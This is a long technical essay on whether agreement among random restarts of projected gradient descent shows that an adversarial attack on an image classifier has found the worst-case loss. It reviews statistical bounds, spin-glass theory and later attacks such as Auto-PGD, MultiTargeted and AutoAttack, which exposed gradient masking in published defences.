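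De Amorim also proves that run number r sets a new record with probability at most 1/r, because each of the r runs is equally likely to be the best. On average, 100,000 runs should therefore produce at most about 12 records, counting the first run, and the next record should take more than 170,000 further runs. These figures hold for every loss function, including one whose maximum is far higher than any loss in the sample, so a best loss that has stopped rising is weak evidence that the search has reached the maximum.

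György and Kocsis (2011) note in *Efficient Multi-Start Strategies for Local Search Algorithms* that, with endless restarts, the search would find the global maximum of any continuous function. Guessing random points without following any gradient would also find it. *Multistart Algorithm for Identifying All Optima of Nonconvex Stochastic Functions* (2021) describes an algorithm guaranteed to find every local minimum with high probability, assuming that each basin has positive volume and that no two overlap. A basin can have positive volume and still be far too small for 100,000 restarts to find.

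### Small basins in 784 dimensions

With hundreds of pixels, mild conditions on the starting point can make a basin much smaller than 0.003% of the box. Suppose PGD reaches some high maximum only if k particular pixels all start in the upper half of their range. Each condition halves the volume, so the basin fills 2⁻ᵏ of the box.

| k | Share of the box | Chance that 100,000 restarts all miss | Restarts for a 95% chance of a hit |
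|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | practically 0 | 3,100 |
| 16 | 0.0015% | 22% | 200,000 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 91% | 3.1 million |
| 30 | 0.0000001% | 99.99% | 3.2 billion |

If a run reaches the maximum only when 20 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels (2.6%) meet some condition at the start, random restarts will usually miss it. Weaker conditions on more pixels have the same effect. For example, if a run fails whenever any of the 784 pixels starts in the lowest 2% of its range, the maximum's basin fills only about 0.00001% of the box, and 100,000 restarts have about a 1% chance of finding it.

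Real basins may be nothing like those in the example. PGD changes the pixels after the start, so the starting values of most pixels may hardly matter, and the highest maximum could easily have a large basin. The example shows only a possibility that the restarts don't rule out. Even in the example, an attacker who started every pixel at its upper limit would reach the highest maximum on the first run.

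### The share of volume that belongs to unseen maxima

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, also estimates how much of the box belongs to maxima that no run has reached. It is the number of maxima reached exactly once, divided by N. If 10 of 1,000 runs each ended at a maximum that no other run reached, the unreached maxima together have about 1% of the volume.

This works because we can treat each run in turn as if it had been the last. That run would have found a new maximum only if no other run reached the same one. The share of runs for which this is true is therefore a reasonable guess at the chance that the next run will find a new maximum. De Amorim warns that the estimate can be erratic when there are few runs, but this is hardly a concern with 100,000.

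Mądry and colleagues don't report whether any two runs ended at the same maximum. The distances between end points suggest that few did. If every end point is a different maximum, the estimate is 1, so almost all of the volume belongs to maxima that no run has reached.

The lack of repeats would also imply a very large number of maxima. A sample of 100,000 runs contains about five billion pairs. If there are M maxima with equally large basins, each pair coincides with probability 1/M, and the chance of no coincidence is about e^(−5,000,000,000/M). This chance is below 5% if M is less than about 1.7 billion, so there would have to be at least roughly that many maxima. Basins of unequal size make coincidences more likely, so M would have to be even larger. The runs would then have visited less than 0.01% of the maxima.

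The evidence therefore has to rest on the unseen maxima being similar to those in the sample, rather than on the runs having covered them all. That inference is safe for typical maxima but not for the highest one. Similarly, measuring 100,000 people gives an accurate idea of how tall most people in a country are but probably misses the tallest.

All of this depends on what counts as the same maximum. Many of the end points may lie on one long ridge or differ only in pixels that don't affect the loss, and merging them could bring the estimate close to zero. De Amorim treats runs with the same final value as the same outcome. If we round PGD's losses to two decimals, nearly all of them will occur many times, and the estimate will again be close to zero. But that only means that the next run will probably end at a loss seen before, which the 3/N bound already implies.

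### Rules for when to stop restarting

Some stopping rules for restarted searches try to judge whether the sample contains every optimum. A well-known one by Boender and Rinnooy Kan starts from the assumption that every number of optima is equally plausible, and so is every way of dividing the volume among their basins. If N runs have found w different optima, the expected total is

w(N − 1) / (N − w − 2)

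and a common choice is to stop once this is within 0.5 of w. *Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species* (2020) applies the rule to a crystal in which an atom has six such minima. Once a search has found all six, the rule requires 92 runs in total. Even so, about a third of searches would stop without having found all six.

In general, the rule requires about 2w² runs. For this reason, *A stochastic optimization algorithm for analyzing planar central and balanced configurations* (2020) criticizes such rules as inefficient for functions with many minima. A search that had found 100,000 different maxima would need a total of 20 billion runs that found no others. If every run so far has found a new maximum, then w = N, the denominator is −2, and the formula gives no usable estimate.

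A stopping rule by Ohsaki and Yamakawa has a similar problem. It compares the likelihood that one more optimum remains with the likelihood that the search has found them all, assuming that the missing basin is about as large as those already found. The search stops when the ratio falls below a threshold such as 0.05. But an optimum seen only once contributes a term that approaches 0.37 as the number of restarts grows, so if every optimum has been seen only once, the search never stops. When de Amorim tried the rule on 34 data sets with a cap of 1,000 restarts, all 200 repetitions reached the cap on 19 of the data sets.

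Rules based on the chance that the next run will improve on the best so far would stop PGD almost at once. Hart's rule uses the number of runs that came within a set tolerance of the best. With de Amorim's settings, it can stop after seven runs if all of them are that close. De Amorim's own rule stops after at most 40 runs at a 5% tolerance on any data set, because of the 1/r bound. It worked well for k-means++, where a median of 32 restarts came within about 0.002% of the best result observed, though that result may not be the true optimum.

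All these rules assume independent runs from the same distribution, and PGD restarts meet that condition. Depending on the rule, PGD's results would lead one to stop within minutes or go on practically forever. Either way, one would not learn how high the unseen maxima are.

### Clustering from high dimension alone

If the runs ended at many different maxima, the histograms may be narrow because all the maxima are about equally high. But if the loss is a sum of many small, independent effects, it would also vary little from run to run, so the histograms could be narrow even if some maxima are much higher.

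McDiarmid's inequality makes this precise. Let F be the final loss of a run, as a function of the d independent starting values of its pixels. Suppose that changing the start of pixel i alone never changes F by more than cᵢ. Then the chance that F differs from its mean by t or more is at most

2 exp( −2t² / (c₁² + … + c_d²) )

An MNIST image has d = 784 pixels. If each cᵢ is 0.001, the squares add to 0.000784, and the chance that a run ends 0.1 or more from the mean is at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. Across 100,000 restarts, the chance of at least one such run is below two in a million. But changing all the pixels together could shift F by as much as 0.784.

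Here is an invented case that meets the condition. Let uᵢ be the position of pixel i within its range at the start, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let the final loss be 0.001 times the sum of all the uᵢ. Across random starts, the final loss has a mean of 0.392 and a standard deviation of 0.008, so 100,000 runs would end between about 0.36 and 0.43. The network would give the correct digit a probability of at least 0.65 in every run. But a run that started with every pixel at the top would end at a loss of 0.784. The correct digit would then have a probability of 0.46, and the network would be wrong if one other digit had all the remaining probability. The histogram of the 100,000 losses would be very narrow, even though every one of those runs missed this adversarial example.

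If the greatest possible change in F stays the same but is divided among more pixels, the band narrows in proportion to 1/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, about four times as many as an MNIST digit, so its band would be about half as wide. Mądry and colleagues saw tighter clustering on CIFAR-10, but this is only suggestive because the two experiments also used different networks and values of ε.

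PGD on real networks may not meet the condition. Near the border between two basins, a slight change to one pixel's starting value could send the run to a different peak, and cᵢ must be at least as large as the biggest change in final loss this can cause. One could test this by changing the starting value of a single pixel, rerunning PGD and recording how much the final loss changes, but Mądry and colleagues report no such test. The clustering could therefore come from equally high peaks, from the averaging effect or from both.

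### Spin glasses, where a gap is proven

For one family of functions, mathematicians have proved that a gradient-based search ends at nearly the same value again and again, and that this value falls short of the maximum. These are the spherical spin glasses, from which Choromanska and colleagues borrowed their explanation of clustered training losses. The search is over points σ on a sphere, meaning lists of d numbers whose squares add up to d. The function is

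H(σ) = d^(−(p−1)/2) · Σ g_{i₁…i_p} σ_{i₁} ⋯ σ_{i_p}

where the sum runs over all choices of p indices. Each coefficient g is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. For p = 3, for instance, every term multiplies three coordinates. The aim is to make H/d as large as possible.

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, worked out the expected number of local optima at each height for large d. They state their results for minima, but the function is symmetric, so the same holds for maxima. Two heights matter here. One is a threshold at 2√((p−1)/p), and almost all local maxima lie close to it. The other is the height at which the expected number of local maxima drops below one, and this is the global maximum. Auffinger and colleagues proved that for even p from 4 upwards, and Subag (2026), in *Geometry of spherical spin glasses*,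 reviews later work that covers every p from 3 upwards. Their formulas give these values:

| p | Threshold | Global maximum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.633 | 1.657 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 1.897 | 2.135 | 11% |
| 100 | 1.990 | 2.731 | 27% |

Many local maxima lie above the threshold, but they are a tiny minority. With p = 10 and as many variables as an MNIST digit has pixels, the formulas predict very roughly 10¹⁰² local maxima. About 10⁶³ of them are higher than 2.0, which is fewer than one in 10³⁸.

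Gradient methods fail to reach this minority. In *Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Optimizing Mean Field Spin Glasses* (2021), Huang and Sellke studied algorithms whose output changes at most in proportion to a change in the coefficients, including gradient ascent with a number of steps that doesn't grow with d. They proved that, for even p, such an algorithm's chance of beating the threshold by any fixed margin shrinks exponentially with d. In *Tight Low Degree Hardness for Optimizing Pure Spherical Spin Glasses* (2025), Sellke extended the result to every p from 3 upwards and to a broader class of algorithms, which includes polynomials of fixed degree in the coefficients. Researchers often use low-degree polynomials as a stand-in for all efficient algorithms, but nobody has proved that the threshold limits every efficient algorithm.

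These results show only that the algorithms can't end much above the threshold. In *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* (2023), Sellke proved that one of them, gradient ascent with a little random noise, doesn't end much below it either. With little enough noise, it gets arbitrarily close to the threshold in a time that doesn't depend on d. Sellke couldn't prove the same for gradient ascent without noise.

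A restart experiment on a large spin glass with p = 100 would therefore produce a single narrow spike of values 27% below the maximum, with no outliers. Extra restarts wouldn't help unless there were exponentially many. An analogue of the PGD conjecture would also be true, since a broad class of gradient methods can do no better than the threshold. The method would do about as well as any other in that class, but its results would still be far from optimal.

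In *Explorations on high dimensional landscapes*, Sagun, Güney and colleagues (2014) ran gradient descent from 5,000 random starts on each of several simulated spin glasses with p = 3. The final energies were scattered for small systems and fell in a narrow band for large ones. Sagun and colleagues argue that reaching the band is good enough in practice. That is fair for p = 3, where the band is only 1.4% from the global minimum, but the clustering would look much the same for p = 100, where the gap is larger.

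They also trained "student" neural networks to copy the outputs of a "teacher". A student at least as large as the teacher can copy it perfectly, so they took the lowest possible cost to be zero. The cost nevertheless levelled off at about 0.017 for students of quite different sizes. If the minimum is zero, the costs clustered far from a known optimum. But if the cost was cross-entropy, its minimum is the average entropy of the teacher's probabilities, which isn't zero, so the students may have been closer to the optimum than 0.017.

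The starting points can also determine the value around which restarts cluster. Sellke's 2023 paper describes simulations of spin glasses that mix terms with different p. The runs began with a noisy phase and then followed the gradient without noise, and their final value depended on how noisy the first phase had been. Two sets of restarts with different starting points could thus each cluster tightly, but around different values.

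The theorems don't carry over to PGD on images, because a trained classifier's weights are far from random and the attacker searches a box instead of a sphere. But they do show that clustered results are not enough to infer that the results are close to the maximum, even when every similar method fails to improve on them.

### Assumptions that would support near-optimality

The inference needs an assumption that connects the unseen maxima with those in the sample. The most direct one is that any maximum well above the cluster has a basin covering at least 0.003% of the box. The 3/N bound then rules out such maxima with 95% confidence. The assumption would hold if higher maxima tended to have much larger basins, but restarts alone can't confirm it, because a high maximum with a tiny basin would probably be missing from the sample.

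Another possibility is to know in advance that nearly all local maxima are close to the global one. *Perspective* (2017) makes this argument for the spin glass with p = 3, where nearly all local optima lie in such a narrow band that stopping at the first one may be enough. The argument relies on a theorem about the whole landscape. To apply it to an image classifier, we would need a comparable theorem or exact maxima for similar networks.

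A statistical model of the final losses could also extend the evidence beyond the sample. György and Kocsis note that some methods treat the results of local searches as draws from an extreme-value distribution, the kind that describes the largest of many random numbers. If the fitted distribution has an upper limit just above the cluster, this suggests that the loss can't rise much further. However, the fit assumes that the highest peaks follow the same distribution as the rest, and an isolated peak may not. Rele (2021), in *A Stochastic Record-Value Approach to Global Simulation Optimization*, studied a restart method that instead assumes the sizes of improvements follow a power law. The method performed poorly when each run was a deterministic gradient search, and PGD is deterministic once it has its starting point.

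Assuming that high maxima have basins large enough for restarts to find is riskier for networks trained against PGD. Training lowers the loss at the points that PGD reaches, so it mostly removes high maxima with large basins. The high maxima that remain are more likely to have small basins.

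## How attack settings and the network shape what restarts find

A basin depends on the attack as well as the network, so the 2017 restarts sampled only the basins of one version of PGD on four networks. Later researchers changed the step size, the surrogate loss, the starting points and the network itself. Several of these changes led to adversarial examples that extra restarts had missed.

### Step size and loss plateaus

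With a fixed step size, PGD can stop increasing the loss before it reaches a peak. Suppose the loss is highest when a certain pixel has the value 0.53, and the pixel is at 0.50 with a step size of 0.05. The sign step moves it to 0.55, past the peak. The gradient there points back, so the pixel returns to 0.50 and alternates between the two values for the rest of the run. A smaller step size would help, but more steps of the same size won't.

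When many pixels jump back and forth across their best values, the final losses cluster below the peak. In an invented example, the loss around an MNIST digit has a single peak well inside the box, and each pixel lowers the loss by 0.2 times the square of its distance from its best value. With a step size of 0.1, each of the 784 pixels eventually jumps back and forth across its best value, at a random distance of up to 0.1 from it. The loss then levels off about 0.52 below the peak in every run. The random distances largely average out, so the standard deviation between restarts is only about 0.02, and the histogram of final losses would be narrow and free of outliers.

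Halving the step size divides this shortfall by four. At the standard MNIST attack's step size of 0.01, it would be only 0.005. But the shortfall also grows with the curvature of the loss, so a step small enough for one network may be too large for another.

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size during the run. The first steps have size 2ε, the full width of the box. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far and continues from there. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, a technique called momentum.

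Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on 1,000 test images per dataset, using adversarially trained networks that included those of Mądry and colleagues. The fixed-step attack had the same momentum and ran for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. Auto-PGD reached a higher average loss than all seven. When given more steps, it explored with large steps for longer, so its loss rose more slowly but ended higher. A first-order attack could therefore reach higher losses than those at which the fixed-step runs levelled off. The averages don't show whether those runs kept stepping around a maximum without reaching it or had reached a lower maximum.

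Auto-PGD lowered accuracy only modestly more than fixed-step PGD. Across 43 networks, each attacked with 100 steps and five restarts, average accuracy was 54.84% under the fixed-step version that most often did best and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Replacing cross-entropy with another surrogate loss lowered the Auto-PGD average much further, to 48.53%.

### A convergence theorem for untrained networks

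Under some conditions, PGD provably gets close to a local maximum of the loss. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) studies a network with one hidden layer of smooth units, a single output and random weights. The loss is the squared error, and the attacker may move the image up to a straight-line distance ε. If the hidden layer is wide enough and both ε and the step size η are small enough, PGD will very probably come within a distance of order √η of a local maximum, in a number of steps of order 1/η².

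The theorem guarantees only that PGD with a fixed step size gets near the maximum. To converge to the maximum itself, PGD has to shrink its steps toward zero, which fits the example of the alternating pixels.

Deng and colleagues see this as support for the 2017 paper. They argue that adversarial training is trustworthy if the local maxima have similar losses and PGD reliably reaches one. The 2017 argument assumes that the end points are local maxima. The theorem would justify that assumption, but it doesn't cover the networks in the 2017 experiment. It requires the width to grow in proportion to d^2.5, where d is the input dimension, which for an MNIST digit means about 17 million hidden units, ignoring constants. It also assumes that the attack follows the gradient rather than its sign, and that the perturbation set is a ball rather than a box.

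The most serious limitation is that the theory assumes the weights of an untrained network. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only the initial phase of adversarial training. They also attacked a multi-layer MNIST network at different stages of training, starting PGD close to points where the loss was lowest. PGD still climbed away from these points easily after a few passes through the training data, but much less easily after many.

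Deng and colleagues also show that, for small enough ε, an untrained network of this kind has only one local maximum on the surface of the ball. PGD then very probably finds the global maximum, and restarts agree because they all end at the same point. A single shared end point doesn't fit the widely separated end points reported in 2017, unless most of the distance between those came from pixels that had no effect on the loss.

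### Attacking each class in turn

Even a perfectly tuned step size cannot help a run that starts on the wrong slope. The one-dimensional classifier of Gowal and colleagues, in which two restarts succeed 75% of the time, shows how the surrogate loss creates such slopes. Let the attacker choose a shift δ between −1 and 1, and compare each wrong class's score with that of the correct class (the numbers here are invented):

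- class 1 minus the correct class: δ − 1.2
- class 2 minus the correct class: −1.5δ − 1.2

The margin loss is the larger of the two. When δ is positive, class 1 gives the larger value, so PGD moves to δ = 1, where the margin is −0.2 and the classifier is still right. When δ is negative, class 2 gives the larger value, so PGD moves to δ = −1, where the margin is 0.3 and the classifier is wrong.

Changing the first line to 0.05δ − 0.065 gives the harder variant, in which two restarts succeed only 25% of the time. Class 1 still can't be the predicted class anywhere, because its margin is at most −0.015, but its margin is now the larger of the two wherever δ is above −0.73. The adversarial example at δ = −1 still has a margin of 0.3, but class 1 has shrunk its basin.

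Gowal and colleagues avoid this with an attack called MultiTargeted, which takes each wrong class in turn and raises its score relative to the correct class, ignoring the rest. A run aimed at class 2 climbs to δ = −1 from every starting point, because −1.5δ − 1.2 has the same slope everywhere. Two runs, one for each wrong class, are therefore always enough to succeed in both versions of the example.

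The same reasoning works for any number of pixels. If a ten-class classifier is linear, each of the nine targeted losses has a constant gradient, so PGD on each loss goes straight to one corner of the box. The best of those nine corners is the global maximum of the margin loss, even if the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Gowal and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers and for networks that are linear throughout the box.

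They also drew a million random one-dimensional classifiers with three classes. Where an adversarial example existed, PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. Ordinary restarts therefore do worst on the networks that are hardest to fool, because a good classifier leaves few wrong classes reachable.

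Gowal and colleagues gave ordinary PGD and MultiTargeted the same amount of computation on four robust CIFAR-10 networks. Extra restarts of ordinary PGD soon stopped lowering accuracy, while MultiTargeted lowered it further on every network. A single MultiTargeted run per class was more effective than hundreds of ordinary restarts. Someone who had seen only the ordinary restarts might have concluded that the search was complete. The results supported the weakest reading of the 2017 claim, that more restarts gain little, on these networks. They were less consistent with the conjecture about other first-order attacks, because MultiTargeted is a form of PGD and therefore a first-order attack.

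On MNIST, by contrast, ordinary PGD was the stronger attack. With 180 restarts, it reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.49%, while MultiTargeted, with 20 runs for each of nine classes, reduced it to 88.89%. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of the loss. They compared gradients at 100 random points around each of ten test images and found that the MNIST network was much less linear than the CIFAR-10 networks. When the loss is curved, aiming at the right class is not enough, and the starting point matters more. On a smaller, more linear MNIST network, MultiTargeted was again the stronger attack.

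Near-linearity may also help explain why the 2017 losses clustered more tightly on CIFAR-10. If the same wrong class outscores the other wrong classes almost everywhere in the box, nearly all runs will climb the same slope. Their losses would then agree, but this agreement would not show that the runs had tried any other class.

### Starting points that look different to the network

Two uniform random starts differ in almost every pixel, but a network may give them nearly the same scores. *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) argues that restarts with similar outputs explore too little because they tend to get stuck in similar local optima.

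A linear score shows why the outputs are so similar. Suppose the score depends equally strongly on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Moving each value by ε in its best direction changes the score as much as possible. With a uniform random start, the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total change in score is only 1/96 of that maximum. Adversarial training should reduce the variation further, since it makes the network less sensitive to small changes.

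Tashiro and colleagues replace the uniform start with a short search. For each restart, they draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class and take two gradient steps of size ε that raise the weighted sum of the class scores. PGD then starts from the resulting point. The extra steps use only gradients, so the combined attack is still first-order.

They compared both kinds of start on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with ten runs on each of 100 test images. The table gives averages over pairs of runs. A cosine similarity of 1 means two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

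| | Uniform starts | Output-diversified starts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between starting images | 1.42 | 2.18 |
| Distance between their scores | 0.38 | 6.41 |
| Cosine similarity of their gradients | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Distance between end points | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| Distance between their scores | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| Cosine similarity of their gradients | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The new starts were about 17 times as far apart in their scores as the uniform ones, but their end points were only about twice as far apart, so PGD removed most of the added variety.

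The uniform column also gives figures for a measurement that Mądry and colleagues described only in words. The expected distance between random points in this box is ε√(2d/3), or 1.42, which matches the measured value. The end points were 19% closer together, at 1.15. If sign steps had driven every pixel value to its limit, that distance would mean that two end points agreed in about 89% of their values and that the angle between their perturbations was about 39°. Tashiro and colleagues don't report how many values reached their limits, and their network differs from the one Mądry and colleagues used in 2017. But the nearly parallel gradients also suggest that these runs were climbing much the same slope of the loss.

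For one CIFAR-10 image, they plotted the margin losses of 100 runs from each kind of start. The uniform starts all had margins near −1, and most of those runs failed, ending below zero. Runs from diversified starts found adversarial examples. We can't infer how common this is from one image chosen as an illustration, but it shows that failed runs can cluster even when another first-order attack finds an adversarial example within 100 runs.

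The results on six published defences are stronger evidence. Adding uniform restarts to a single PGD run lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points, and switching to diversified starts lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17 points. On all six networks, the second drop was at least twice as large as the first. The bound on the volume of unseen basins still holds in such cases, but it applies only to uniform starts, and an attacker can start elsewhere.

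### Networks on which only rare starts succeed

How a network was trained can also determine whether a few restarts are enough. In 2018, Kannan and colleagues proposed several defences that act on a network's logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities. Logit squeezing penalizes large logits during training, and clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of pairs of unaltered images. Neither needs an attack during training, so both take much less computation than adversarial training. They also seemed to work well against PGD with its usual settings.

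In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained networks in this way and attacked them more thoroughly. On MNIST, the usual attack took 40 steps of 0.01, which is too few to cross the box. They searched over step sizes and step counts, settled on 200 steps of about 0.2, and then added restarts. The table shows the accuracy on 1,000 test digits, with ε = 0.3.

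| Training method | Usual settings, one run | Better settings, one run | Better settings, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For logit squeezing, the better settings account for 31.6 points of the fall and the restarts for another 34.0. For adversarial training, they account for 2.5 and 4.7 points. The split could differ if the restarts were added first, but Mosbach and colleagues report no test of 10,000 restarts with the usual settings. It also treats the step size and the number of steps as one change.

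Restarts broke very different shares of the digits that each network still classified correctly after one run with the better settings. They broke 340 of the 390 digits left for the network with logit squeezing. The adversarially trained network lost only 47 of its 927, so most of its apparent robustness survived, but the single well-tuned run had still missed adversarial examples for about 5% of the remaining digits.

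To see why the restarts mattered, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the losses of 10,000 runs on individual digits for the network with clean logit pairing. They marked a loss of 2.30, above which a ten-class network must misclassify the image. On some digits, only unusually good starting points led to losses above 2.30. The histograms have the same form as those Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, but they show rare successful runs that Mądry and colleagues did not see on their images.

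A few restarts can easily miss such a run. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, 20 restarts will all fail 98% of the time, and the researcher will see 20 similar, low losses.

Plots of the loss along two random directions showed that, around many digits, the networks trained with logit methods had a bumpy loss surface with numerous local maxima. But a bumpy surface does not prove that a network is weak. Adversarial logit pairing, which compares the logits of an image with those of its attacked version, produced an MNIST network with a local maximum at the unaltered image, and that network still kept 88.9% accuracy under 10,000 restarts.

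Restarts mattered less relative to settings on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST in the tests by Mosbach and colleagues, who used ε = 16 on CIFAR-10, twice the usual limit. For logit squeezing, better settings lowered the accuracy from 27.0% to 7.0%, and 100 restarts lowered it further to 1.7%. For adversarial training, better settings lowered it from 16.0% to 7.6%, and the restarts lowered it to 6.7%. Gowal and colleagues also found that restarts mattered more on MNIST.

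Some CIFAR-10 networks are more sensitive to restarts, though. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on small ImageNet images before adapting it to CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 57.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 57.2% under 100 steps, so the attack seemed to have converged. Mosbach then attacked it with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts and reduced the accuracy to 52.9%.

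Restarts may not explain the whole 4.3-point drop. Mosbach's figure comes from 1,000 test images, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3 points. Hendrycks and colleagues don't mention a subset for the 57.2% or give the accuracy on Mosbach's images before the restarts. Croce and Hein later measured 54.92% on the full test set with a mixture of attacks, which suggests the true drop may have been smaller. Even so, more restarts can change a result that barely changes with more steps.

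### Networks on which every run fails alike

On a bumpy loss surface, another restart may succeed, but other networks give PGD so little information that all the restarts fail in the same way. This is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients are poor guides to them. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), following earlier work by Athalye and colleagues, lists three kinds of unhelpful gradients: those that are missing or incorrect, those that depend on randomness in the network, and those that are too small or too large to use.

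Cross-entropy gradients can become too small when a network is extremely confident. The gradient is a sum of the logits' gradients, each multiplied by a factor that approaches 0 as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. If the correct class's logit is 110 higher than every other logit, each of the other classes has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the computed gradient is also zero.

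When the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so PGD doesn't move. If this happens throughout the box, every run ends where it started, with a loss of zero. The histogram of 100,000 restarts would be a single spike, and the end points would have the same distances and angles as random points. Two of the three main observations from 2017 would therefore appear even though the attack had done nothing. The third would not, because the loss between two end points would be flat rather than lower in the middle. Masking this extreme cannot explain the 2017 results on adversarially trained networks, where the loss clearly rose during the runs, but it shows that agreement between runs can mean little on its own.

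Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD barely reduced the accuracy. Croce and Hein then divided all the logits by a constant of up to 1,000, which makes the network less confident but doesn't change which logit is largest, so every predicted label stays the same. The gradients reappeared and PGD became far more effective.

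Their remedy is a surrogate loss that rescaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio:

−(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class. The numerator, with its minus sign, is the margin loss. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant leaves the ratio unchanged, because the numerator and denominator scale by the same factor.

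One run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left a defence by Pang and colleagues with 89.48% accuracy. Five runs with the new loss left it with 0.49%, and a version that targeted nine wrong classes in turn left it with 0.00%. The network had almost no robustness, but the cross-entropy attack missed nearly all of the adversarial examples.

Changing the loss is not always enough, because some networks have gradients that are misleading rather than small. A defence by Xiao and colleagues makes the network's output jump abruptly as the image changes. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 39.99% using cross-entropy and 32.34% using the new loss. Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs, reduced it to 20.44%. Restarts did help once the attack no longer relied on gradients. With ten restarts and twice as many tries per run, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a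 sample of 500 images.

Croce and Hein noticed another sign of masking in their tests of step sizes. A fixed step of 2ε, large enough to move a pixel from one limit to the other, worked badly on most networks but worked best on a few defences. They suggest that those networks had unsuitable gradients, and that PGD did better with such large steps because it behaved like an informed random search.

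### Stable accuracy as a test for gradient masking

Some papers on new defences nevertheless treat stable results over restarts as evidence against gradient masking. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that multiple restarts did not lower its networks' accuracy and takes this as a sign that there is no masking.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses a similar principle, that a stronger attack should not greatly lower the accuracy of a truly robust network. A large drop therefore suggests that the network is not truly robust. But the absence of a drop is reassuring only if the second attack was actually stronger. If masked gradients stop every run in the same way, an attack with 1,000 restarts is hardly stronger than an attack with one.

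The logit-squeezing defence in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) shows how misleading a plateau can be. Shafahi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with logit squeezing and random noise, then attacked it with PGD on cross-entropy. The network's accuracy was 52.3% after one run, 50.84% after two, and 49.86% after both eight and nine, which they describe as a plateau.

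They also tested longer runs, using the loss of Carlini and Wagner. Accuracy was 49.73% after 20 steps, 42.36% after 100 and 40.94% after 1,000. So accuracy had stopped falling with more restarts even though PGD could still lower it by about nine points. The two tests used different losses, so they don't purely compare restarts with steps, but the plateau was clearly well above the network's true robustness.

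The curve would probably have flattened anyway. Newly broken images become rarer with each restart, as new record losses do. This happens whether the remaining images are robust or have adversarial examples with small basins of attraction.

Researchers often use a set of warning signs from Athalye and colleagues, which *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) applies to its own defence. There is reason to suspect masking in any of these cases:

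- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

The list does not include a plateau over restarts. The checks on it are more useful because most of them compare PGD with a different attack or a different limit, so they can expose a failure that all PGD runs share. But a network can pass some of these checks and still look more robust than it is. Shafahi and colleagues' network passed the third, since its accuracy fell to 0.00% when PGD could change pixels without limit.

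The second sign can point to a badly tuned attack rather than a defective network. Mosbach and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. SPSA reduced accuracy to 92.9%, while PGD with its usual settings reduced it only to 95.2%. A single PGD run with better settings reduced it to 92.7%, so poor tuning could explain the earlier gap, which looked like masking.

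Random sampling is also a weak check on whether PGD has missed adversarial examples. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* tried 100,000 random points around each image on which PGD had failed and found no adversarial examples. But random noise rarely fools even an undefended network, so this search would probably have found none even if they existed.

Restarts are more informative when the attack or its settings also vary. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) checks its defence with 100 output-diversified restarts, several other attacks and a plot of how the loss grows with ε. The choice of attack matters less for some narrower claims. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses three restarts to check a comparison between two types of network. The restarts made the attack succeed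 more often on both types, but the same type remained more vulnerable. This supports the ranking, provided neither type masks its gradients more than the other, but it does not show that PGD came close to the maximum loss on either.

Many evaluations now use AutoAttack, a fixed combination of two forms of Auto-PGD and two other attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and varied attacks. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to count an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

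A single run can also reveal some problems. A high share of zero gradients suggests gradient masking, and a loss that is still rising at the last step means the run was too short. If the loss has levelled off, the attacker can continue from the end point with half the step size. If the loss then rises further, the run had not reached a local maximum, even if many restarts stopped at the same loss.

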